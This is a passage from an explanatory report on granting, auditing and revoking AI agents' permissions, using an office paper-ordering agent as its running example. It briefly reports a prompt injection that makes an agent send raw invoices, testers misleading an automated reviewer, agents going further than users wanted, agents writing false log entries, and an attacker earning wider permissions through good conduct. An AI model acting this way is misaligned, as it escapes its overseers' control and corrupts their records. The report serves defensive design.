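| An automatic check at every run | A program compares the delivery address with the office's current one before each order | A supplier starts delivering late, and nobody wrote a check for that |
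| A question when the agent crosses an escalation limit | The agent asks before a third order in one month | The agent buys glossy paper once a month and never reaches the limit |
| Wider permission after good conduct | After six orders without a complaint, the agent may pay $45 a box instead of $30 | The six orders don't show how the agent will use the extra $15 |

### How often should the grantor renew?

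The main merit of an expiry date is that it ends a permission even when everyone has forgotten it. But the date doesn't depend on whether the reason for the permission still holds. Bucci and colleagues hold that authority should end once nothing justifies it, and treat a fixed duration as a practical way to shorten the time in which somebody can use a stale permission. A permission can also expire while the reason for it still holds. If this happens during the manager's holiday, the office may run out of paper.

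The right interval between reviews depends on what a review costs and how much harm drift does before the next one. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a review costs *c* dollars of the manager's time, drift begins *r* times a day on average, and it costs *L* dollars a day until a review finds it.

If the manager reviews the permission every *T* days, the reviews cost *c*/*T* a day. The chance that drift begins in any one interval is about *rT*. On average it begins halfway through, so it lasts *T*/2 days and costs *LT*/2. The expected loss is therefore *rLT*²/2 per interval, or *rLT*/2 a day, and the total daily cost is about

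*c*/*T* + *rLT*/2

Longer intervals save on reviews but let drift run on. The cost is lowest where its slope, −*c*/*T*² + *rL*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*))

With *c* = $5, *r* = 1/200 and *L* = $20, the best interval is √100, or 10 days. Reviews and drift then cost $0.50 a day each, for a total of $1. The manager needs only rough estimates of these numbers, because reviewing every 5 days or every 20 would raise the total only to $1.25.

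The calculation so far assumes that every review finds the drift. Suppose instead that each review finds it with probability *p*. The drift still lasts *T*/2 days on average until the next review, but each review that misses it adds another *T* days. On average, (1 − *p*)/*p* reviews miss it before one finds it. If *p* is 1/2, one review misses it on average, so the drift lasts *T*/2 + *T* = 1.5*T* days, three times as long as before. The daily cost becomes *c*/*T* + 1.5*rLT*, which is lowest at *T* = √(*c*/(1.5*rL*)) = √(5/0.15), or about 5.8 days. At that interval, the permission costs about $1.73 a day.

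In the model, a manager who overlooks half the problems should therefore review almost twice as often. This may be wrong, because the model assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch a problem. A manager who misses a wrong address because the renewal screen doesn't show it will miss it every time. The model also assumes that *p* stays the same however often the manager reviews, but it may fall when reviews are more frequent. If the manager catches half the problems when asked every ten days but only a quarter when asked every five, drift lasts an average of 15 days with ten-day reviews and 17.5 days with five-day reviews.

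The paper agent also does most of its harm when it orders, about once every four weeks. A review just before each order would cost $65 a year and could catch drift before the office paid for the order. A review every ten days would cost about $180 a year, and most of those reviews would have no new order to check.

### Does asking more often make people less careful?

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

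The drop is consistent with repeated requests wearing down attention, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. People were probably also less careful in the practice environment than they would be with their own code. Renewing one permission four times a year would hardly tire a manager, but a manager with 40 such permissions would face 160 renewals a year.

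Approval rates are weaker evidence. Anthropic's figure for Claude Code rose from 93% in March 2026 to the 97% mentioned earlier, but a high rate needn't be a sign of fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99% of the requests it gets from the company's coding agent, Codex. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't accept everything by reflex. However, people may reject a plan just because they dislike it.

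Some developers say they don't always read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, allowing them to choose several answers. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

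*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands, without looking closely. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. It was higher among people who knew of security or privacy problems with agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on volunteers' reports about themselves, so the true figures may be higher.

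Tired users also grant standing permissions to stop the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which can do almost anything on the machine. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that in 80 of 290 incident reports, users had approved all actions in advance. A system that asks too often can therefore end up with broader permissions than one that asks less.

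### What should a renewal request show?

A badly designed permission request wastes the user's attention even if it is rare. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

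In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. A second group also saw the exact details, the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. A third group saw all of this plus a statement of the combined effect, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and approved 24.2%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, so the clearer lesson is that people need to see the instruction and the agent's earlier steps.

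The fuller screens took longer to review, with a median decision time of 33 seconds for the combined statement and 16 for the short description. Approvals of harmless requests also fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. The renewal model gives a rough estimate of whether the better screen is worth using. If it doubles the cost of a review and raises the catch rate from 45% to 76%, the best interval between reviews grows from about 5 days to 11, so the manager would answer about half as many questions at almost the same total daily cost.

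The renewal screen for the permission to order paper could show that the agent has placed three orders since January, totaling $1,680, and had them delivered to Elm Street. A manager who has since moved would probably notice the old address.

Wu and colleagues also asked developers when they wanted an agent to check in. Among the most common answers, 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Developers tended to want questions where they had seen agents go wrong. Of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to ask when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. Basing an escalation limit on past failures is sensible, but it leaves out failures the grantor hasn't yet experienced.

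### Letting a second model answer

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the fatigue by sending most requests to a model instead of a person. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August. When the checking model blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. The decision goes back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

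In the experiment with the planted commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them, far more than the testers did. Earlier, it had caught 83% of 52 real cases from inside Anthropic in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI's version lets Codex act freely inside a sandbox (a restricted part of the computer), and a separate agent reviews any request to act outside the sandbox. In an example based on the company's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three cases reached a person. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that it doesn't see what happens inside the sandbox.

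In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated the user's one-time approval of a similar action earlier in the session as standing permission. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against the same inference, because repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference.

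A reviewing model may also miss drift. In the design Anthropic described in March, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not what the agent had read, so that hostile text couldn't influence it. It therefore wouldn't receive an email about the office move, and wouldn't flag an order for 20 boxes that matched an old message asking for 20 boxes.

### A standing permission that can't act by itself

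*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a system designed partly for agents that run periodically without a user present (another system for confining agents' tools has the same name). AgentBound splits the permission in two. The owner signs a long-lived "standing delegation", which names the agent, the widest scope it may have, how often it runs and a final expiry date. The agent can't order anything with this document, whose only use is to produce a short-lived "task delegation" at the start of each run.

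Suppose the paper agent runs every morning.

1. AgentBound checks that the standing delegation is still valid.
2. It fetches the current version of the owner's "constitution", a signed set of rules about how the agent should behave.
3. It issues a task delegation for this run, with a scope no wider than the standing delegation, a short lifetime and a hash of the constitution.
4. When the agent proposes an order, AgentBound compares it with the delegation, the constitution and a description from the supplier of what the action does.
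5. The strictest of the three results decides whether the order goes ahead, waits for a person or fails. AgentBound keeps a signed receipt of the decision.

This resembles an OAuth refresh token, except that each AgentBound run also uses the owner's current rules. If the manager moves to a smaller office and adds a rule against storing more than 15 boxes, the next run follows it without a new authorization. The new rule can only narrow the permission, because the constitution cannot allow anything the delegation refuses.

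The manager still has to write the rule. If everyone is busy with the move and nobody updates the constitution, AgentBound fetches the old rules every morning and attaches them to a new task delegation.

Kaul and colleagues have published the design of a benchmark for AgentBound but no results, so their evaluation doesn't yet show how well any of this works. Each test will pair a proposed action, a delegation, a constitution and a supplier's description with the correct decision. The benchmark will measure how often AgentBound decides correctly, how many forbidden actions get through and how much delay the checks add. It will also compare the full system with versions that leave out the constitution, the supplier's description or both.

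Good results would show that the software applies written rules correctly, but not that the rules match what owners want. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that enforcement depends on the quality of the constitutions. None of the five planned groups of tests specifically covers standing delegations, so the benchmark may not test what happens when an owner changes the rules between two runs.

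### What can a check at action time know?

In their draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and colleagues argue that a system must check an agent's delegated authority when the agent acts, not only when the system issues the credential. They compare the problem to a familiar software flaw in which a program checks a file, somebody swaps the file, and the program then uses the new one. Authority can likewise change between the check and the action. A person who loses authority partway through a job usually stops, but an agent keeps going unless someone has designed it to stop.

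When a check fails to return an answer, most systems carry on. Bucci and colleagues want them to refuse unless a designer has justified an exception in advance, for example because stopping would be dangerous. The paper agent can safely refuse, because if it can't reach the office's address list this morning, it can try again tomorrow. The draft also recommends closer checks on actions with greater consequences, because checking everything equally leads people to grant broad authority just to end the interruptions.

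The obvious reply is that a check can use only the conditions someone wrote down and the information someone connected to it. Moving the check to action time gives it newer facts but no new conditions. Bucci and colleagues themselves note that there is no standard way to record why a grantor gave a permission, so a system has little to go on when it tries to tell whether the reason still holds. For the paper order, the manager might write these conditions:

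- the delivery address matches the office's current address;
- no earlier order is still on its way;
- the agent uses the same model as when the manager last reviewed its orders.

Each condition covers one change that the manager thought of. A broader condition would have the agent ask whenever an order differs in any way from the last one the manager reviewed. The agent would then ask about glossy paper or a new contract clause even if nobody had foreseen either, but it would also ask more often. It would not ask about the office move, because the order would be unchanged.

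An agent may also be unable to tell whether a written condition is met when it acts. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, discuss a purchase request that times out, leaving it unclear whether the seller received it. A seller can recognize a repeated request if it has the same identifier, but this doesn't help if the agent then orders from a different supplier. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the item as possibly bought until the first seller confirms what happened. For the office, the condition about earlier orders should therefore also block a new order when it is unknown whether the last one went through.

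Permission can also depend on whether the agent is fit for the job. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a test in which an agent lost some of its authority after market conditions changed and later regained it. This happened because the evidence for trusting the agent applied only under certain conditions, which someone had to define beforehand.

Written conditions can still reduce both the agent's questions and its mistakes. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold. The agent would then tell the manager when a condition fails, and an expiry date would cover changes the conditions don't mention.

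### Can an agent earn a wider permission?

Employers often give a new employee a small budget and raise it after a few months. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* applies this idea to agents beneath the fixed ceiling described earlier. At grant time, the grantor sets the ceiling, *B*, which contains every action the agent may ever take under the permission, and a smaller set of actions it may take at first. The system can later propose a different set, and the active permission at time *t* is

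*P*(*t*) = proposed set ∩ *B*

The active permission can expand only if the agent meets conditions set in the grant, and raising *B* requires a new grant. The manager might set the ceiling at $45 a box from any of the three suppliers, but start the agent on plain paper from Northside at up to $30.

The grantor also lists which changes can happen without suspending the permission. Any other change suspends it, even if every order would still be below the ceiling. The list might allow a small software update but not a new model or a new tool. A change in the kind of work matters too, because an agent that moves from drafting emails to sending them can do more harm with the same software.

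The paper proves that the agent can't exceed the ceiling as long as a monitor outside its control checks every action and correctly bounds what each one can do. The proof doesn't depend on how good the evidence of conduct is. But an agent that can produce this evidence itself may earn everything up to the ceiling. An attacker who controls the paper agent could have it place six sensible orders and then start overpaying. Starting with a lower limit may then protect the manager no better than starting at $45, although it still reduces the damage from honest mistakes until the limit rises.

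A firmer limit needs evidence that the agent can't produce, such as an outside audit or a person's signature. "Six orders without a complaint" is weak evidence by this standard because the manager may not have looked. It would be better if someone at the office had checked six deliveries against their invoices and signed for them.

Earned permissions also tend to accumulate. Once the agent has qualified for the higher price limit, it has no reason to give that limit up, so it eventually holds everything up to the ceiling. The paper therefore suggests removing any part of the permission that the agent hasn't used for a while. This reduces the usual exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the same part again.

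*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) turns conduct into a score, with trust, stability and risk each between 0 and 1:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

The score determines which of six levels of authority the agent gets. With these weights, an agent with perfect trust and the highest possible risk gets the same score as an equally stable agent with trust of 0.6 and no risk. A good record can therefore make up for a dangerous situation, which is hard to defend if the danger comes from something the agent has never faced. The simulator attaches no actual permissions to the levels, so its results don't show what an agent could do at each one.

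The proposal for a fixed ceiling has no measurements yet, but it lists what a first study should record, including how often harmless changes suspend a permission and how often users have to reauthorize the agent. Such a study should also record how closely the people who grant permission watch the agent, because they may watch it less closely as they come to trust it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to scrutinize actions less before approving them, and they used no more safeguards than other developers.

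## How can a grantor find out which permissions exist and how they were used?

A manager who no longer watches the agent closely can still review what it did. Suppose the office audits its agents at the end of the year. It must answer three questions, each of which requires different records.

| Question | Record that answers it | In the paper example |
|---|---|---|
| Which permissions exist? | A list of every grant, with its holder and date | Each supplier has a record of one grant, and nobody has a list of all three |
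| What do they allow? | The terms of each grant, compared with what the agent has used | The agent may spend $900 on an order and has never spent more than $560 |
| Was each past action within them? | The action, together with the permission and rules in force at that moment | On March 3, the agent ordered 20 boxes under the permission from January |

A grantor needs a complete list of grants, the terms of each one, and a log of the agent's orders. Without the terms, the grantor couldn't tell that one of the grants covers 2,000 boxes, and without the log, they couldn't tell whether the agent had ever ordered that many. The log alone isn't enough because it omits any permission the agent hasn't used yet, which may be the most dangerous one.

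### People forget what they have connected

Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, compared the app access people remembered granting with the access their accounts listed. They asked 432 Google users whether they had ever given an outside app access to their account. Later, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read Google's list of connected apps. Of the 95 in this group who had answered "no" or "unsure", 52 had granted access.

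Of the 214 participants, 143 had at least one connected app, not counting services they only signed in to with Google. The median was three apps, and one person had 49. The researchers asked each person about up to three of their apps. A third of those asked couldn't recall authorizing at least one of the apps, and about half hadn't known that at least one could access data in their account. Some had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this ended its access, but the grant was still in their Google account.

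About 80% of the people with connected apps said they rarely or never reviewed the list of those apps. After seeing it, 43% wanted to remove at least one. That figure may be too high, because people tend to tell researchers what seems responsible. The gap between what participants remembered and what their accounts showed is firmer evidence, although the participants were younger than the general population and the data are from 2021.

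Most participants wanted a reminder to review the list, 55% of them monthly and 37% yearly. 53% wanted apps to ask for approval for every access. They would probably regret this, because an app that checks a calendar every hour would ask for approval 24 times a day.

In a newer survey about consent screens, *OAuthHub* (2026) asked people about access requests from Zoom, Uber and Notability. More than 90% understood that each app would get full access to the data in question. This is a best case, because people read a screen more carefully when answering questions about it than when they are in a hurry. Still, it suggests that many users could understand a grant when they make it and forget it within a year.

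An agent's permissions are harder to review because they are spread over several services. Google's list covers only Google, and each paper supplier has a separate one. The office needs its own list showing the holder, the service, the date, the person responsible and the reason for each grant. The reason matters most, because the services don't record it.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies also lose track of their grants, and a theft in August 2025 forced hundreds of them to check theirs. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March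 and June, then got into Drift's cloud servers and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

Salesforce accepted the chat agent's tokens from anyone who presented them, so the thief did not need to trick the agent. Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the exports from August 8 to at least August 18. The thief queried customer accounts, user records, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other systems.

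Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) mentions "a small number" of customers. Both may be accurate, since Google was counting possible victims and Salesforce has many customers.

According to Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, the thief first logged in to the company's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent the next two days learning what it contained and how many requests the system would accept. On August 17, the thief exported the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into those cases, including 104 Cloudflare API tokens that the company later found.

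Salesforce credits its security teams with noticing unusual activity. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) also refers to Salesloft "detecting the incident". Neither statement describes what led to the detection. The two companies revoked Drift's tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare did not hear that it was a victim until August 23, six days after the export, although it had logs of the thief's activity all along. Cloudflare now recommends watching for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places, both of which had occurred in its account.

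Even after the warning, companies needed to know what they had connected. *Salesforce Customers Targeted in New Data Hacks Through Salesloft Drift* (Martin, 2025) quotes an August 26 notice in which Salesloft said that the theft didn't affect customers who hadn't linked Drift to Salesforce. Two days later, Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as possibly stolen.

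Elastic, a software company, hadn't been told that the theft affected it, but it investigated because it knew that it used Drift, and found one exposed email account. Sophos (2025) reported that its Secureworks business had shut down Drift and all its connections in April, four months before the exports. Sophos itself still used Drift, though without a direct link to Salesforce. A company's list of its own grants doesn't include those its suppliers have made, so Sophos also had to ask the outside companies that processed its data about their connections to Drift. One hadn't yet answered.

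### Comparing granted access with used access

A company can look for unnecessary permissions by comparing what each permission allows with what its holder has done. Any permission that went unused during the period reviewed is a candidate for removal. For example, a chatbot that passes on visitors' questions probably doesn't need to export every support case at once.

Suppose the office buys through a single purchasing service that has logged the paper agent's requests for 90 days.

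| Permission | Granted | Used in 90 days | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prices | Three suppliers | Three suppliers, every day | Keep it |
| Place an order | Up to $900 | Three times, $560 each | Lower the limit to $700 |
| Change the delivery address | Yes | Never | Remove it |
| Read saved payment cards | Yes | Never | Remove it |
| Cancel an order | Yes | Never | Keep it |

The log shows that the agent hasn't used any of the last three permissions, but they call for different responses. The agent has no good reason to change the address or read the cards. It does need to be able to cancel an order if it discovers that it has bought the wrong paper, which hasn't happened yet.

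A longer log can still miss a permission that the agent rarely needs. Suppose the agent needs to cancel an order once every two years on average, at random times. The chance that no such need arises within *t* years is e^(−*t*/2), which is about 88% for 90 days and 61% for a full year. The office would need six years of logs to reduce the chance to 5%, and it would have replaced the agent several times by then.

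Somebody therefore has to decide which unused permissions are for emergencies. The office can keep such a permission and have the service notify the manager whenever the agent uses it. These notices would be rare enough that the manager might read them. For an emergency action that nobody can undo, the service could require approval instead, provided someone can answer in time.

The comparison can also make a bad permission look necessary. If the agent had bought glossy paper at $44 all year, each order would have cost $880, and the $900 limit would look about right. A thief's requests also count as use unless somebody recognizes them.

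Balash and colleagues suggest that Google could automatically end the access of apps that people no longer use. Google's list didn't show when anyone had last used an app. One participant wanted it to show both when he had last used an app and when the app had last used his data. The difference matters for agents because they are supposed to work while the user is away. A rule that ends access after three months without a request would never remove a forgotten agent that reads the stock count every morning. A better test is whether anyone still wants the results, but the service has to ask a person to find out.

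### Who wrote the log?

To check past orders, the manager might open the agent's log and read "March 3: 9 boxes left, ordered 20 boxes of plain paper from Northside, $560." If the agent wrote that line, the manager has only the agent's own account of the order. A language model can record the action it planned instead of the one it took. An attacker who controls the agent can make it write a false entry or delete the line later.

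The Drift thief tried the last of these, deleting the export job, which was the main evidence, less than half a minute after the export from Cloudflare finished. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from logs the deletion hadn't affected. The manager should likewise compare the agent's log with Northside's invoices and the bank statement, which the agent can't edit.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes ways to make a log harder to alter. In one, each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes the entry for March 3, it no longer matches the hash in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the office should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. This can reveal later changes to an entry, but not an entry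 that was false when written or an order that the agent never logged.

### What a signed receipt lets an auditor recompute

An ordinary log also leaves out why the system allowed an action. AgentBound, which gives an agent a short-lived permission for each run, produces a "governance receipt" for every decision. The receipt identifies the delegation, the version of the owner's rules (the "constitution") and the version of the supplier's description that AgentBound used.

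AgentBound fills in the receipt as soon as it has evaluated a proposed action. The agent signs the receipt, then AgentBound signs both the receipt and the agent's signature. If either one later changes the receipt without the other, the other's signature no longer matches. But if the office's staff control both signing keys, they can produce a new receipt with two valid signatures. Kaul and colleagues assume that the keys are safe and that the receipts are in a ledger that allows additions but no changes.

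Here is what a receipt might contain for an order of glossy paper, and what an outside auditor could do with it.

| Part of the receipt | In this order | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Order 20 boxes of glossy paper at $44 from Northside | Whether Northside's invoice matches |
| Context | 9 boxes left | Nothing, without another source for the count |
| Delegation | The manager's permission, up to $45 a box | Whether it was valid and covered the order |
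| Constitution | Version 3, with its hash | Whether the stored copy of version 3 has the same hash |
| Judgments and outcome | All three permit the order | Whether the same inputs give the same result again |
| Signatures | The agent's and AgentBound's | Whether they are genuine, using the public keys |

Because AgentBound applies fixed rules, the auditor can check a decision without access to the agent or its language model. Running the recorded action through the old versions of the rules should give the same decision. If the manager changed the constitution in April, the auditor can still judge the March order by version 3. This works only if someone has kept version 3, since a document can't be recovered from its hash.

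Replaying the decision can't correct a false input, such as a wrong stock count. A receipt also doesn't prove that the order went through, because AgentBound creates it before the action. AP2's receipts, by contrast, come from the seller and its payment processor. In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign, and the receipt lists human approval as a requirement. It doesn't record who gave the approval or when, which an auditor would want to know.

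An agent that orders without going through AgentBound leaves no receipt. The auditor can catch this by comparing the number of receipts with the number of supplier invoices. If there are 13 invoices and only 12 receipts, one order bypassed AgentBound.

### An order that passes every check and is still unwanted

The glossy order above passes because the permission covered it, the rules allowed it, the signatures are genuine, and the invoice matches. The manager never wanted glossy paper, but no signed document records that.

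Kaul and colleagues define the failure they want to prevent in nearly these terms, as an action that passes the service's own authorization check but falls outside the owner's intent. An auditor can recompute whether an action was permitted (in *P*), but has only the part of what the manager wanted, *I*(*t*), that the manager was able to write into the constitution.

Better signatures wouldn't help. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed something, which is routine, from proof that a person understood and intended a particular result. The second kind is an open problem because a language model's reasoning lies between the goal a person approved and the action the agent took, and that reasoning leaves no cryptographic record.

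The office can instead ask the manager about each order. At the end of the experiment on permission rules described earlier, Yan showed participants only the actions the assistant had carried out, and they marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". A manager could do the same for 13 paper orders in a few minutes, and a single "Not what I wanted" beside the glossy paper would be a good reason to rewrite the permission. Salerno and colleagues conclude that users also care whether they can undo an action and work out afterward what happened, so the review screen should help with both. For example, it could show the last day to return the paper.

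Nobody can review everything a busy agent does. Suppose the mail agent sends 1,000 replies a month and the manager reads 50 at random. If 20 of the replies are unwanted, the manager has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one, and so will probably notice the problem within two months. If the only unwanted reply is one that accepts a five-year contract, the chance of seeing it is 5%. The manager should therefore read every reply that commits the office to something and sample the rest.

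### Linking the agent to the person

All of this assumes that the auditor knows which agent acted and for whom, but the records often don't contain that information. Claude's scheduled tasks, for example, act under the user's name at connected services, so a service's log may look the same whether the user or the agent sent a message. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that an agent should have its own identity, never impersonate its user, and be able to act only when a user has delegated authority to it.

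The problem grows when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the office's assistant asks an ordering agent to restock, and that agent has a third agent choose the paper. Northside's log records an order from the office's account, the ordering agent's log records a request from the assistant, and the assistant's log mentions the manager's permission. Each entry may be correct, but without a reference shared across the logs, nobody can tell which permission led to which order, or which of the three agents picked the glossy paper.

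Surapani and colleagues call this the "attribution gap". They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. They infer that accountability is missing in about three quarters of deployments, if the survey is representative. The survey doesn't support this inference, because an organization that can trace actions in nine out of ten systems also falls outside the 28%.

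One proposed remedy is the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. It starts with a signed record of what the person authorized, and each agent that passes the work on adds a signed entry. The auditor can then follow the chain from the order for glossy paper back to the manager. The chain is complete only if every agent adds its entry, which is hard to ensure when different companies run the agents.

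A simpler method is to attach the same identifier to every step, such as a number for the manager's permission. The auditor can then search each log for that number and reconstruct what happened, but so can anyone else who has several of the logs. If a personal assistant used a single number for its owner's groceries, pharmacy and travel, those companies could combine their records and learn far more about the owner than each knew separately.

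The assistant could give each company a different number and keep the table that connects them. An auditor with the table can still follow the chain, but the companies can't match their customers by number, though they may still be able to match them by name or address. Investigating a theft across several companies then takes longer, because the companies need the owner's help to link their records. Anyone who steals the table can also connect all the numbers.

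A complete log is also a security risk because it can include information worth stealing, such as the user's instructions, personal data the agent retrieved and details of its credentials. Cloudflare's support cases were also records of past conversations, and they exposed 104 tokens. Surapani and colleagues recommend removing or encrypting sensitive fields, restricting who may read the log and for what purpose, and limiting how long anyone keeps it. The office could keep the price, product and permission number of each paper order for several years but delete the agent's copies of the manager's emails after a month. However, if someone later disputed the agent's choice of glossy paper, the email that might have explained it would be gone.

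## What must happen for a revoked permission to stop having effects?

Suppose the audit convinces the manager to revoke the paper agent's permission at Northside. That may take one click, but paper can still arrive afterward, because revoking a credential doesn't stop work the agent has already started with it.

### What revoking a token does

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013; RFC 7009) is the standard for revoking OAuth credentials. It defines an address at the authorization server where the agent's software can send a token it no longer needs. The server checks that the token belongs to that software and invalidates it. This procedure is for the software, so the manager would instead end the grant on Northside's account page, if there is one.

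The result depends on which token the software asks the server to revoke. If it sends the refresh token, the server should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant, if it can. If it sends only an access token, the server may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent can use that to get a new access token right away. A success message doesn't prove that a token was revoked, because the server returns the same message for a token it doesn't recognize. Lodderstedt and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an invalid token is already useless. As a result, software that sends the wrong string by mistake gets a success message while the real token still works.

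Servers must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but are only advised to support revoking access tokens. Some services look up each access token at the authorization server, so a revoked one fails the next time the agent uses it. (Withdrawing an ERC-20 approval is similar, because the token contract reads the current allowance before every transfer.) Other services accept self-contained tokens, which contain the permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature. The service can check these without contacting the issuer, but then it can't detect that one has been revoked. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a proposed standard for publishing lists of revoked tokens expired without adoption.

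### One revocation, two deliveries

Suppose Northside uses self-contained access tokens that last an hour, and its warehouse program works through the day's orders at noon.

| Time | What happens | What the revocation changes |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent gets an access token | – |
| 9:10 | The agent orders 20 boxes, and Northside puts the order in its queue | – |
| 9:20 | The manager removes the agent's access on Northside's website | The refresh token stops working |
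| 9:40 | The agent has no confirmation of its first order, so it orders again | Nothing. The access token is genuine and unexpired, so Northside accepts the order |
| 10:00 | The access token expires, and the agent asks for another | Northside refuses |
| 12:00 | The warehouse program ships 40 boxes | Nothing. The program runs on Northside's own credentials and doesn't check the agent's |

The office owes $1,120 for plain paper, and the two orders went through for different reasons. The 9:40 order depended on a token that stayed valid after the grant ended, so ending tokens faster would have stopped it. The 9:10 order no longer depended on any token, so the warehouse would still ship those 20 boxes even if Northside deleted every credential the agent has ever held.

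People tend to revoke a permission when they notice the agent doing something wrong, which is when it is most likely to still have a usable access token. If the manager revoked the permission at a random moment, the agent would almost never have one, because it orders so rarely.

### Shorter lifetimes and pushed signals

Shorter token lifetimes are the simplest way to reduce the delay. With five-minute tokens, the agent would have needed a new one for the 9:40 order, and Northside would have refused it. But an agent that works all day then has to renew its token 288 times instead of 24, and it stops whenever the authorization server is down for more than a few minutes. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter lifetimes and found they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

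Alternatively, the authorization server can notify other services of a revocation as soon as it happens. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, 2024) standardizes such messages. One organization, the transmitter, sends signed notices of security events to another, the receiver. The transmitter can push each notice, or the receiver can request new ones.

The framework's companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines what the notices mean. Its events include a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in the details a token contains. The notice of a revoked session identifies whose session has ended and can include the time, the reason and who ended it. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) applies the profile to "human or robotic users", so it can cover AI agents. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved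 final versions of both specifications in September 2025, and its *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets out the minimum a product must support to work with others.

Microsoft's version shows how this works in practice:

1. A program gets an access token from Entra, Microsoft's identity service.
2. An administrator revokes all of a user's refresh tokens, and Entra sends a notice to services such as Exchange, which handles email.
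3. The program presents its access token to Exchange. Exchange checks the token and also looks for a revocation notice about that user.
4. Exchange finds one and refuses, although the token hasn't expired.
5. The program goes back to Entra, which asks the user to sign in again.

Microsoft aims for an almost immediate response but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. At Northside, a 15-minute delay would have ended the agent's access by 9:35, in time to refuse the second order. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) compares this with waiting 60 or 90 minutes for an ordinary token to expire.

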